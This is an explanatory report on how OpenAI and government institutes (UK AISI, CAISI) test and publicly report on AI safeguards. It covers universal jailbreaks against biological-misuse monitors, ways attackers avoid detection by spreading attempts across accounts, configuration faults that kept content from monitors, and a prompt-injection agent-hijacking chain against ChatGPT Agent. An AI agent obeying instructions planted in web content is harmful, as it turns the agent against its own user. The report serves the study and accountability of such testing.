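# How AI developers report outside tests of their safeguards

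## Who tests AI safeguards before release, and where the results appear

Safeguard testing means attacking the protections around an AI model to find out whether someone could get past them to misuse it. The tests discussed here concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Developers put safeguards around these models because a model that can explain virology to a student can also explain it to someone who hopes to start an epidemic. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests such models, describes misuse safeguards in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) as technical measures that keep users from getting harmful information or actions from an AI system. In ordinary use, "safeguards" also includes rules about who may use the system.

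Before releasing a new model, some developers let outsiders try to break its safeguards. Some of these testers work for governments, chiefly at UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Others belong to contracted red teams, which are private organisations or groups of experts that a developer hires to attack the safeguards. The testers report their findings to the developer first. The public learns of them, if at all, mostly from the developer's own system card, a document that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. A developer may also write a safeguards report, which explains its protections and why it considers them sufficient, but it often keeps that report internal and gives outsiders a summary.

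### Layers of safeguards, and the search for universal jailbreaks

UK AISI's guidance for developers sorts safeguards into three groups. System safeguards act on what passes between the user and the model. Access safeguards prevent certain people from using the system. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time as attackers learn.

System safeguards usually include refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, and one or more classifiers. A classifier, or monitor, is a separate model that screens conversations and blocks content that breaks the developer's policy. Under account enforcement, a user whose messages repeatedly trigger the classifier may lose their account. Developers can also restrict riskier functions to customers they have vetted.

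Someone trying to misuse the system has to get past all the layers together, so a tester who beats one layer has not yet beaten the system. There can also be gaps between the layers. For example, a classifier that doesn't cover uploaded files or the model's tool calls gives no protection against misuse through them. For both reasons, the most important thing to test is the launch configuration, which is the exact combination of model, classifiers and settings that the public receives.

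A jailbreak is an input or strategy that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. In April 2024, UK AISI tested several publicly available models and found their safeguards vulnerable to even basic jailbreaks, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). But a single prohibited answer seldom enables a catastrophe. Making a biological weapon takes a long series of steps, and a person who needs a model's help with one of them probably needs it with many, including troubleshooting, so they need a jailbreak that keeps working.

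A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. Suppose an attacker needs fifty prohibited answers, and each takes twenty attempts to extract with its own trick. The attacker makes a thousand attempts, of which 950 fail, and any failure may set off a classifier and count against the account. With a universal jailbreak that takes two hundred attempts to develop, the attacker needs about 250 attempts in all, and most of the risk of detection comes during development.

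Testers look for universal jailbreaks, and the difficulty of finding one counts as a result alongside whether the search succeeds. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) relies on the reasoning that if building a universal attack triggers many moderation flags, monitoring should catch the attacker along the way. This reasoning is sound for a lone attacker with one account, but it is weaker against someone who spreads the attempts over many accounts, and it offers little reassurance once somebody else has built the jailbreak and shared it.

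### What a model can do, and what a misuser can reach

A capability test measures what a model can do with its refusals removed, while a safeguard test measures whether someone trying to misuse the model could get at that ability in practice. Testers need different access for each. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, UK AISI asked developers for both the version of a model they intend to deploy and a "helpful-only" version with its refusals largely removed. It also asked to be able to switch safeguards on and off, and for access to fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples.

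Testers study the helpful-only model itself in a capability test, but use it as a baseline in a safeguard test. A jailbroken answer may be vaguer or less accurate than the model's best answer. Comparing it with the helpful-only model's answer to the same question shows how much of the underlying ability the jailbreak released.

Readers can misjudge a model's risks if they confuse capability tests with safeguard tests. UK AISI's spring 2026 evaluation of the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found that it was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations from end to end. This is evidence of strong capability, but it doesn't establish whether an ordinary customer could get the product to do the same work. A broken safeguard, in turn, matters little if the model has no dangerous knowledge. Safeguard results can also become outdated if the developer tightens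 or loosens a classifier after the tests. A trained model keeps its abilities, though better methods may reveal more of them.

Some outside tests cover both capabilities and safeguards. DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISI, is a set of 600 chemistry questions, each with possible good and bad uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on it. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%, which is a capability finding. The models also answered in most scenarios even where they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. That finding bears on safeguards, but only on how models respond to direct questions, which is an easier test than a red team trying to defeat the protections.

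### The institutes and their legal standing

The British institute was founded as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where eleven countries and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. Within about six months, the institute had tested a frontier model before its release. The UK government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gave it a focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Its remit excluded bias and freedom of speech. The minister responsible, Peter Kyle, nevertheless described the institute's work as unchanged. UK AISI says it has over 100 technical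 staff.

The American body also began as an AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. In April 2024 it agreed with its British counterpart to test models jointly, and late that year the two published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the American institute would become CAISI. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made the center industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. Its duties include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

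By late October 2026 the center had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches President Trump's campaign to replace the term "AI" with "SI", which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's duties in almost the same words as in 2025, with the new abbreviation substituted. OpenAI and Anthropic call the center CAISI in their accounts of working with it, so the older name is still the convenient one to use.

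US CAISI and UK AISI both work through voluntary agreements. OpenAI says it was among the first companies to sign with both. Anthropic also has agreements with both, and *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that each institute evaluated several iterations of the company's protections. Microsoft followed with two agreements in May 2026, which *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says expressly include assessing safeguards. UK AISI says in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that such work is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers secure their systems.

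In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, published in mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out that UK AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. A day later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in the country's handling of AI, including statutory powers for model access and independent verification of safety claims.

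This may change. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October 2026 the government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. For now, the existing arrangement continues. The Cabinet Office announced the same month, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government.

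The White House settled the details of a set of voluntary AI tests in August 2026. These measure hacking ability, so they are capability tests. An official gave no immediate details of how the results would be reported (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework behind the tests was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

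Because access is voluntary, the developer decides whether an outside tester gets a given model and has a large say in what the tester sees, which affects how much a test can show. An institute that depends on the developer's goodwill also has a reason to keep relations friendly. This is not evidence that either institute has softened a finding, but readers have reason to ask on what terms a test took place.

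Contracted red teams are even closer to the developer, which chooses and hires them. They can add a great deal of labour and specialist skill, but they cannot easily offer the freedom from conflicts of interest, including in choosing which risks to examine, that UK AISI's *Early lessons* claims for independent evaluators. There is also less public information about contracted red teams. OpenAI's 2025 account, for example, gives several paragraphs to the two institutes but covers the rest of its biological safeguard testing, internal and external, in one sentence, which mentions "various other third party partners" without naming them.

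### One test, from access to publication

A safeguard test that runs its full course has six steps. The parties do not all see the same ones.

| Step | What happens | Who knows it at first hand |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The developer supplies a version of the system, sometimes with a view of its internals | Both, but only the developer knows how that version differs from the later launch configuration |
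| Attack | The tester tries to defeat the safeguards | The tester; the developer sees at most what its logs record |
| Report | The tester describes the findings to the developer | Both |
| Patch | The developer changes something to stop the reported jailbreak | The developer |
| Retest | Someone tries again to defeat the safeguards | Whoever makes the attempt |
| Publication | The developer, the tester or both describe the test | Readers see only the finished text |

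Outside testers can get much more access than customers do. For work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of its monitor models. It also turned off selected protections so that the institute could test the others separately. Testers call a partial view of the internals grey-box access. It helps them find weaknesses faster, but it makes the results harder to interpret, because a real attacker would not see the internals or be exempt from account bans.

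A test may understate the danger if the testers have two weeks and attackers have as long as the model stays on sale. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the one due for release, but it treats how similar they must be as an open question.

Testers design and run the attacks. UK AISI prepares its evaluations, including draft reports of results, before it receives the model so that it can start immediately. Its 2024 plan had three tiers: automated tests that take a few days, a standard tier with manual work and new attack strategies that takes one to two weeks, and an elevated tier with full expert red-teaming that can take several weeks. The institute also wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests, to protect the integrity of its evaluations. The developer may therefore have only a partial view of how the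 testers spent their time. This matters most when testers find nothing, because a statement that they found no universal jailbreak could describe a three-day search by two people or a two-month search by a large team, and these support very different conclusions.

The findings then go to the developer. In the OpenAI collaboration, the company received detailed vulnerability reports and met with the testers about once a week. Developers may not receive everything, however. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that it was still working out how much to share so that a developer could trust a result and act on it without learning the institute's full methods, and how to disclose findings that touch on national security.

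Patching is the step least visible to outsiders. OpenAI says it responded to UK AISI with engineering fixes to the product, fixes to how it enforced its policies, and further training of its classifiers. These changes differ in how much they prevent. A developer can train a classifier on the examples a tester submitted, which can block those examples but miss close variants, or it can redesign the component that failed. "Fixed" can describe either change, even if the developer has written it but not yet put it into the product.

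Only a retest can distinguish these. The tester may check whether the original attack and its variants now fail, and whether the launch configuration contains the patch. A retest is independent only if someone other than the developer runs it, which requires renewed access to the changed system and enough time before release. OpenAI describes doing this with UK AISI: the institute probed the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and testing began again. If a report arrives shortly before launch, the developer may have time to patch the system and check the patch itself, but not for the institute to retest it.

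UK AISI has published extensively, including evaluations of named models' cyber capabilities and research on attack methods. In February 2025 it issued *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a step-by-step plan with a template that developers can use for their own assessments. But the main accounts of the 2025 safeguard work with OpenAI and Anthropic were the companies' own posts. CAISI confirmed that it had worked with both companies, and NIST then referred readers to their websites for details. One reason to withhold details is that a full description of a jailbreak would let others reproduce it. The law also requires only partial disclosure.

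An outside test does not amount to certification, either. UK AISI wrote in *Early lessons* that the science was too young for independent evaluations to give confident assurance that a system is safe. When a system card records that the institute tested a model, the entry establishes that a test took place. How much more a reader can take from it depends on the answers to four questions:

1. What did the testers find?
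2. What did the developer change?
3. Who checked the change?
4. Who wrote the public account?

If a developer answers the first two questions in detail but leaves the third blank, the reader knows of a weakness and has only a promise about it. The answer to the fourth affects how much the reader can rely on the other three. If the tester has also published an account, the reader can compare the two. Otherwise, the reader has only the developer's account of all six steps, including the attack, which the developer did not carry out.

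## ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5: the UK institute's attacks reported as patched

In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking the protections that OpenAI was building to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent on 17 July and GPT-5 on 7 August. OpenAI described it in the system card for each product and in a 12 September post about working with the two government institutes. The three accounts cover overlapping work, but in each one OpenAI counts different things and reports the repairs at a different stage.

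ChatGPT Agent could operate a web browser, run commands in a terminal and read a user's connected files. It was the first product OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which in the company's risk policy means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could do this and chose the classification as a precaution. Because of the classification, OpenAI had to show that its safeguards were good enough.

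OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes three layers of safeguards. Training taught the model to refuse all help with weaponization and to withhold detailed, actionable answers on biology that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology and passed them to a second monitor, a reasoning model that judged whether a response was safe to show. Automated systems and human reviewers also looked for accounts to ban. On a deliberately hard set of examples, the second monitor caught about 84% of the content it should have caught, so protection depended heavily on how the layers worked together.

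### Seven universal attacks and a promised retest

The card covers UK AISI's work in a single paragraph. The institute began with o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, and an earlier version of the safeguards. Over four rounds of attack and patching, it found seven universal attacks that later also worked in early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI supplied the biological questions that the testers tried to get the model to answer, so "universal" presumably means that an attack worked across OpenAI's set. The card doesn't give the size of the set or the share of questions on which each attack succeeded.

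Seven attacks carried over from o3 to early versions of ChatGPT Agent, so the weaknesses were evidently not limited to o3 and may have been in components that the two systems shared. If OpenAI was patching between rounds, those early versions may not yet have included the patches, which would be an ordinary engineering delay. Or the patches may have worked for o3 but failed in a product with a browser and a terminal, which would be a reason to doubt later patches as well. The card is compatible with both explanations.

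OpenAI then wrote that the seven attacks "were all patched" and that it would share the updated system with UK AISI for further testing. On the day of release, UK AISI had not yet tested the updated system, and only OpenAI had vouched for the patches.

The four rounds probably included some rechecking, since each new round tested a system that OpenAI had already strengthened. But the card gives no results for any of the seven attacks after it was patched, and it does not break the total down by round. Five attacks in the first round and none in the last would suggest that the safeguards were getting stronger, while an even spread would suggest that testers were still finding attacks at a steady rate when the card was published.

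Sixteen submissions from OpenAI's expert red teamers exceeded its internal risk thresholds, and the company wrote in the card that it resolved each of them "prior to deployment". It did not use those words about UK AISI's seven attacks. The difference may be accidental, because the card was published on launch day and describing attacks as patched most naturally means they were patched by then. Still, OpenAI doesn't expressly say in the card that the seven patches were in place at launch.

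OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing that a government team had found seven ways through its defences. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised the company's "thoughtful, proactive approach" on behalf of the biosecurity programme of NTI, an American nonprofit. The praise is reasonable for the design and the disclosure, but it doesn't show whether the patches held.

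Despite the patches, OpenAI acknowledged in the card that people might discover unknown universal jailbreaks after release. On launch day it published *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which invited outside researchers to find one prompt that would get ten biological and chemical questions answered. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) extended the challenge to the next model on 5 September. One advantage of these programmes over the tests in the card is that participants attack the product the public receives.

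### A bypass still open when GPT-5 came out

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) appeared three weeks after the first card. UK AISI had early access to gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering, and found several "model-level" jailbreaks. These defeated the model's trained refusals without making its answers any worse, but OpenAI's monitor flagged the resulting content, which is roughly how layered safeguards are supposed to work. OpenAI says the model produced this content "to the user" and the monitor "subsequently flagged" it, but doesn't specify whether the user could read it first. This leaves some doubt about how much the monitor prevented.

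One of the jailbreaks evaded every layer. OpenAI wrote on release day that the jailbreak "is being patched", so the company appears to have released GPT-5 with a known bypass that it had not finished fixing. OpenAI does not call this jailbreak universal in the card.

OpenAI used the same monitor models for GPT-5 as for ChatGPT Agent. It did not test them again for the new release, and the card reprints the July results. The August bypass therefore defeated monitors of the kind that OpenAI had described as patched in July. The bypass may have relied on a weakness that nobody had found before, in which case the July patches could still have worked against the attacks they were meant to stop. If it was instead a variant of one of the seven earlier attacks, a patch was too narrow. The bypass does not prove that ChatGPT Agent was exposed, because an attacker must also get past the model's own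 refusals, and the two models had different training.

OpenAI argued here, as it did again in September, that the flags set off during development would lead to a ban. This was a prediction, because OpenAI had switched off account bans for UK AISI, so the testers never found out when a ban would have stopped them.

The ChatGPT Agent card contains some evidence that the enforcement process works. OpenAI ran two days of its red-teaming traffic through the process. Every red teamer active in those two days ended up in the queue for high-risk human review, and staff banned their accounts. This suggests that people who probe heavily will be noticed. But safety depends on how much they could extract before the ban, and the card gives neither that nor the time the reviews took.

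GPT-5 also made enforcement harder. It was the first model with the High classification that OpenAI offered through its API, which lets other companies build products on its models. A single developer's account may carry requests from thousands of people. OpenAI introduced a field that developers can use to tell their users apart, and said it might revoke the access of developers who declined to use it after repeated harmful requests. The threat of a ban is weaker because, as OpenAI acknowledged, it can be hard to know whether the developer or one of the developer's users is trying to extract dangerous information.

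### Faults that kept content away from the monitors

In the September post, OpenAI gave a larger number and described the faults in more detail. It reported that UK AISI's work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and August.

OpenAI's engineering fixes in response included repairs to configuration faults that could let malicious content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. Even an accurate monitor would miss this content, because it never examines it. Attacking the whole product can reveal gaps of this kind that measuring a classifier on test examples cannot. OpenAI singled out this end-to-end testing as especially beneficial.

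Configuration faults are also easier to fix conclusively. Once an engineer routes the missing content to the monitor, anyone with access can check that it arrives. Retraining a classifier only makes an attack less likely to succeed, and the tester has to try many variants to measure the reduction.

In July, OpenAI wrote that its system-level protections covered 100% of ChatGPT Agent's production traffic and scanned user messages, calls to external tools and final outputs. That description overstated the protections if the configuration faults were present at launch, but it may have been accurate if OpenAI had already repaired them. The September post does not say when the faults existed or which of the two products they affected.

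OpenAI improved the monitors against a set of universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had discovered, partly by hand and partly with automated attack techniques. It also measured their performance on the same set, but published no scores. Even a high score would not show how well the monitors work against attacks outside the set.

### How special access changes a result

Unlike ordinary attackers, UK AISI had grey-box access, an exemption from account bans, and custom configurations that OpenAI built in response to its findings.

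When a monitor blocks ordinary customers, they learn that the attempt failed and perhaps little else. A tester who can read the monitor's reasoning may learn which part of the request it flagged, and can then change that part. The policy text shows roughly where the line is between permitted and prohibited content. With some protections off, the tester can find a way past each one separately and then try to combine the methods. Without account bans, the tester loses only time when an attempt fails.

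All this speeds up the search, so the number of attacks found is a poor guide to how many an outsider would have found in the same period. OpenAI itself writes that some of the failures would be much more difficult for malicious users to encounter. That seems right, since a weakness found in one component while others were switched off might not be usable against the complete product.

But special access helps more with finding an attack than with using it. A tester may need to see the monitor's reasoning to devise a method, but once the method is finished, it works for anyone who types it in. Someone whose account is banned still knows the method. The seven attacks were first developed against o3 and then worked in another product, so this knowledge can remain useful beyond the system on which someone gained it.

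For these reasons, an attack found with privileged access is good evidence that a weakness exists and weaker evidence about how soon a criminal would find it. UK AISI kept finding attacks. It would have been more reassuring if testers with this much help had searched hard and found nothing, because an outsider would then seem unlikely to succeed.

### The institute's view, in OpenAI's words

According to OpenAI, UK AISI believed that the full moderation system's safeguards became substantially stronger during the work. Towards the end, developing a universal attack that evaded the whole system required sophisticated techniques and set off many flags.

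This claim implies that universal attacks on the full system were still possible near the end of the period, but harder. The post doesn't quantify the added difficulty. It mentions "a large number" of flags without giving the number, and it includes neither the hours of work nor a comparison with the attacks of May.

OpenAI's account also does not make it entirely clear which views are the institute's. OpenAI says UK AISI judged that the safeguards had improved. The next sentence, on skill and flags, has no attribution but seems to support that judgement. The prediction after that, that monitoring would lead to a ban, looks like OpenAI's own inference.

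UK AISI published its own post on the collaboration a day later. It confirmed that OpenAI had provided the in-depth access the work required, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. The post contained no findings or assessment of the fixes, and it referred readers to the companies' websites. AISI presumably did not think OpenAI's account was badly wrong, since it was willing to send readers to it. This is some support for the relayed view, but much less than a statement from the testers with their numbers would be.

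The institute may have had little freedom to publish more. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviews and approves publications by its third-party assessors, to protect confidential information and check factual accuracy. But OpenAI lists its work with UK AISI separately from those assessments, so the post's contract excerpts do not establish what terms applied to the institute.

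Press coverage added little on this point. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* took its description of the findings from the companies' posts and included one outside opinion. Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University who studies AI and cybersecurity, said commercial models were becoming harder to jailbreak with each release and mentioned GPT-5's additional guardrails. This agrees with the direction of change OpenAI described, but it is a general impression and isn't specifically about the biological safeguards.

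OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports on safeguards describe the configuration tested, the method used to draw out the attack, and the budget or effort allowed, and that the test match the kind of attacker the claim is about. OpenAI's own 2025 accounts only partly meet this standard. They identify the models and mention manual and automated methods, but give no hours or team size for UK AISI. The ChatGPT Agent card does give hours for FAR.AI, a private tester, so such figures were not always too sensitive to publish.

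Some of the further testing promised in July very probably took place. The cycle of testing and strengthening continued through the release of GPT-5, and UK AISI could hardly have judged the improvement without seeing later versions. But the September post does not report that UK AISI tried the seven attacks again and saw them fail, and it does not mention whether OpenAI finished patching the GPT-5 bypass. By July 2026, in its material on GPT-5.6, OpenAI was describing retesting as a regular step that it carries out itself after reproducing and mitigating a reported jailbreak.

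### Seven attacks, more than a dozen reports

UK AISI's director later wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute's biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", including new universal jailbreak paths (Beaumont, 2025).

| Account | What it counts | Work covered | State of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent card, July 2025 | 7 universal attacks | Tests that began on o3; attacks later reproducible in early ChatGPT Agent versions | All patched, with further testing to come |
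| GPT-5 card, August 2025 | Several model-level jailbreaks, one of which evaded all layers | gpt-5-thinking | Patch for that one in progress |
| OpenAI's post, September 2025 | More than a dozen vulnerability reports | May to August, both products | Various fixes, with no total |
| Beaumont, end of 2025 | Dozens of vulnerabilities | OpenAI and Anthropic together | No count of fixes |

"Seven" and "more than a dozen" almost certainly count different things. A universal attack is a working method for getting past the safeguards, while a vulnerability report might describe one attack, several related attacks or a configuration fault that nobody had yet turned into an attack. The July figure also could not include anything UK AISI found in the weeks before GPT-5's release. Adding the GPT-5 jailbreaks and the configuration faults to the original seven could plausibly bring the total to a dozen,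 but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

OpenAI wrote of seven universal attacks "that were later reproducible" in early versions of ChatGPT Agent. This could mean that the institute found seven in all and every one carried over, or that it found more than seven on o3 and only seven still worked in the new product.

The fixes are just as hard to compare. In July, OpenAI said it had patched all seven attacks. In September, it said it had "triaged" the reports, or sorted them by urgency, and that some led to one kind of fix and some to another. OpenAI did not say in September that every report led to a fix, and there can be good reasons to leave one alone, for example if another layer already blocks the attack. Beaumont's figure doesn't resolve this, because it combines two companies and comes without a definition of "vulnerability".

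OpenAI could have resolved most of this without describing any attack, by publishing a numbered list of findings with the date of each, the affected layer, whether the fault was present at launch, and whether UK AISI had retested the fix.

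## The US center's tests: the ChatGPT Agent exploit and the wider record

In the summer of 2025, while UK AISI was trying to get past the biological safeguards on OpenAI products, including ChatGPT Agent, its American counterpart, CAISI, was looking for ways an outsider could use ChatGPT Agent against its user. The agent could act on websites where the user had logged in.

Nearly everything public about the case comes from OpenAI's September post, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which also describes the British work. By then, OpenAI had worked with CAISI for more than a year, evaluating its models' abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Attacking the security of a finished agent was new to the partnership, and OpenAI called it a preliminary step.

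### Two software flaws and a hijacked agent

CAISI's team, which combined expertise in cybersecurity and AI agent security, found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI describes them as traditional cyber vulnerabilities, the kind found in ordinary software. At first, CAISI thought the product's other security measures made them useless to an attacker.

After further analysis, the team got past those measures by adding an agent-hijacking attack. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, defines agent hijacking as inserting malicious instructions into data that an AI agent may take in, causing it to take harmful, unintended actions. The instructions could be in a web page or an email that the agent has to read to do its job, and the agent may treat them as commands from its user.

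The full exploit chain worked about half the time. According to OpenAI, a sophisticated attacker could, under certain circumstances, have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where they had logged in. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

A success rate of about 50% is high for an attack of this kind. Someone who can place the same hidden text in front of many agents doesn't need it to work every time. But OpenAI doesn't give the number of trials behind the figure or describe the "certain circumstances" in which the attack was possible, which might have been rare. The rate also doesn't measure how likely a criminal was to build the same chain. The government team that built it had early knowledge of the system's architecture and still nearly dismissed the flaws.

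CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers were the ones who first believed the flaws were unexploitable, which would mean that the developer underrated a warning until the testers proved it wrong. OpenAI's post attributes the mistake to CAISI. The post is the better authority because CyberScoop was working from the companies' posts, but it is still OpenAI's description of what the testers thought.

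### A finding made after launch

OpenAI says that early access to ChatGPT Agent helped the CAISI team understand the architecture, and that the team "later red-teamed the released system". CAISI therefore found the exploit after deployment, though readers could easily assume otherwise because the post is about government partners and early access.

OpenAI says the collaboration took place in July, so the attack probably dates from the two weeks or so after the launch on 17 July. In its post, OpenAI does not say when the flaws were found or fixed. If they were in the product at launch, customers were using a vulnerable agent until OpenAI fixed them. OpenAI also does not say whether it checked for signs that anyone else had found the flaws first.

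The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2024) reported that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models both before and after their public release. Testing after release lets the tester attack the launch configuration, but the public bears the risk while the tester is still looking for flaws.

### Why this was not a jailbreak

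The user is the victim in an agent hijacking, whereas in a jailbreak of the kind UK AISI was developing, the user is an attacker seeking information that the model should withhold. Most of the safeguards against biological misuse therefore offer little protection against hijacking. There are no grounds for banning the victim's account, and the hijacked agent may only open a page and submit a form, which a classifier trained to recognise dangerous biology isn't designed to block.

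CAISI's result is therefore evidence about product security, meaning whether outsiders could turn the product against its users. It is not evidence about whether ChatGPT Agent would have helped someone make a weapon. Conversely, OpenAI's patches for UK AISI's seven universal attacks would not have protected a user from hijacking. A reader who learns only that government testers "red-teamed ChatGPT Agent" cannot tell which of these risks they examined.

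### What a repair within one business day could close

OpenAI says that it received reports of the attacks immediately and fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. That speed is plausible for the software flaws, because an engineer can correct a specific fault in code. The exploit also needed every step to work, so blocking one would have stopped it.

Hijacking is much harder to prevent than the two software flaws are to fix, because an agent that reads web pages will always read text written by strangers. OpenAI does not specify which part of the chain it repaired. It may have fixed the two flaws and left the agent about as easy to hijack as before, though a hijacker would gain less. OpenAI's post also does not mention CAISI running the chain again after the fix. CAISI may well have done so, since the two teams were in contact, but the only public evidence that the repair worked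 is OpenAI's own statement.

OpenAI's later measurements suggest that hijacking remained a problem for some time. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports how well models resisted known attacks in which malicious instructions arrive through connectors, the links between a model and outside services. GPT-5.1, a successor to the GPT-5 of August 2025, scored 64.9%. GPT-5.4 scored 99.8%, and GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%.

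OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a broader automated test of attacks hidden in third-party content, on which resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The difference is larger than it looks, because if every attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 18 attempts for an even chance of at least one success at the lower rate and about 330 at the higher rate. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures and can reuse whatever works. The figures also come from OpenAI's own attack tools. NIST concluded from CAISI's early experiments on hijacking that evaluations need to adapt as new systems close off known attacks. No list of known attacks would have contained CAISI's exploit chain against ChatGPT Agent, for example.

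### CAISI's own account

CAISI's public statement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), appeared on 25 September, thirteen days after OpenAI's post. The three-paragraph statement describes the companies' posts as reporting "concrete security improvements made as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations". It does not name ChatGPT Agent or mention the two flaws, the success rate or the speed of the fix.

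NIST and OpenAI also divide the credit differently. NIST writes that CAISI completed its evaluations in partnership with UK AISI, while OpenAI credits CAISI with the exploit and UK AISI with the biological testing. NIST's statement is too general to show who did what. It may not conflict with OpenAI's account, because NIST was describing the work with OpenAI and Anthropic together, including CAISI's attacks on Anthropic's classifiers.

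Like UK AISI, CAISI referred readers to OpenAI's post, which is some endorsement of it. The endorsement is weakest for the two details that matter most here, the exploit's 50% success rate and the fix within one business day, because NIST repeats neither.

CAISI has published technical work on agents in its own name. Besides the hijacking experiments, it partnered with the security company Gray Swan and others on a large contest in which participants developed new attacks against AI models and their defences. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes that work. Naming an unfixed flaw in one company's product is more delicate, but people who find ordinary software vulnerabilities often publish an advisory after the company has fixed the flaw, giving the dates, affected versions and severity. A similar advisory from CAISI would have answered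 most of the questions above without revealing how to carry out the attack.

### CAISI in OpenAI's system cards

System cards are the other place where CAISI's work becomes public. The GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, has two entries for the center, both about capabilities. For each, OpenAI gave CAISI two checkpoints (saved versions of the model), one representative of the version it would launch and one that refused fewer requests.

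In biology, CAISI worked with other parts of the US government to examine whether the models could give technical help to biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. The tests "did not indicate a broad increase" in such capabilities over the helpful-only version of GPT-5. That baseline was already high, because OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as having High capability in biology, and it treated GPT-5.5 the same way. Capabilities may still have increased in particular areas, since the finding only concerns a "broad" increase. The tests also examined help for experts, while OpenAI's definition of High capability is about help for novices, so the finding does not establish whether the models meet that definition.

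In CAISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on a set of hacking puzzles and a benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities. CAISI's specialists also tested the model by hand and found it marginally better than GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI coding model, on tasks that included finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and choosing targets. OpenAI reports no scores for these tests, so readers can't judge how uncertain the results are. For UK AISI's capability tests, it reports success rates with margins of error, such as 90.5% plus or minus 12.9 points on expert-level tasks.

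According to OpenAI, the specialists who did the manual probing used the launch versions of the model and switched to the one with reduced refusals when they met a refusal, since the aim was to test capability. They must therefore have seen which requests the launch versions declined. That would be useful evidence about safeguards, even if only about the model's trained refusals, but the card has no count of the refusals or description of what triggered them.

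The cross-references in OpenAI's card reflect the same division of labour. The entry on UK AISI's cyber testing points to a separate safeguards result, in which the institute found a universal jailbreak. The entries on CAISI point only to each other, and the safeguards section names UK AISI but not CAISI.

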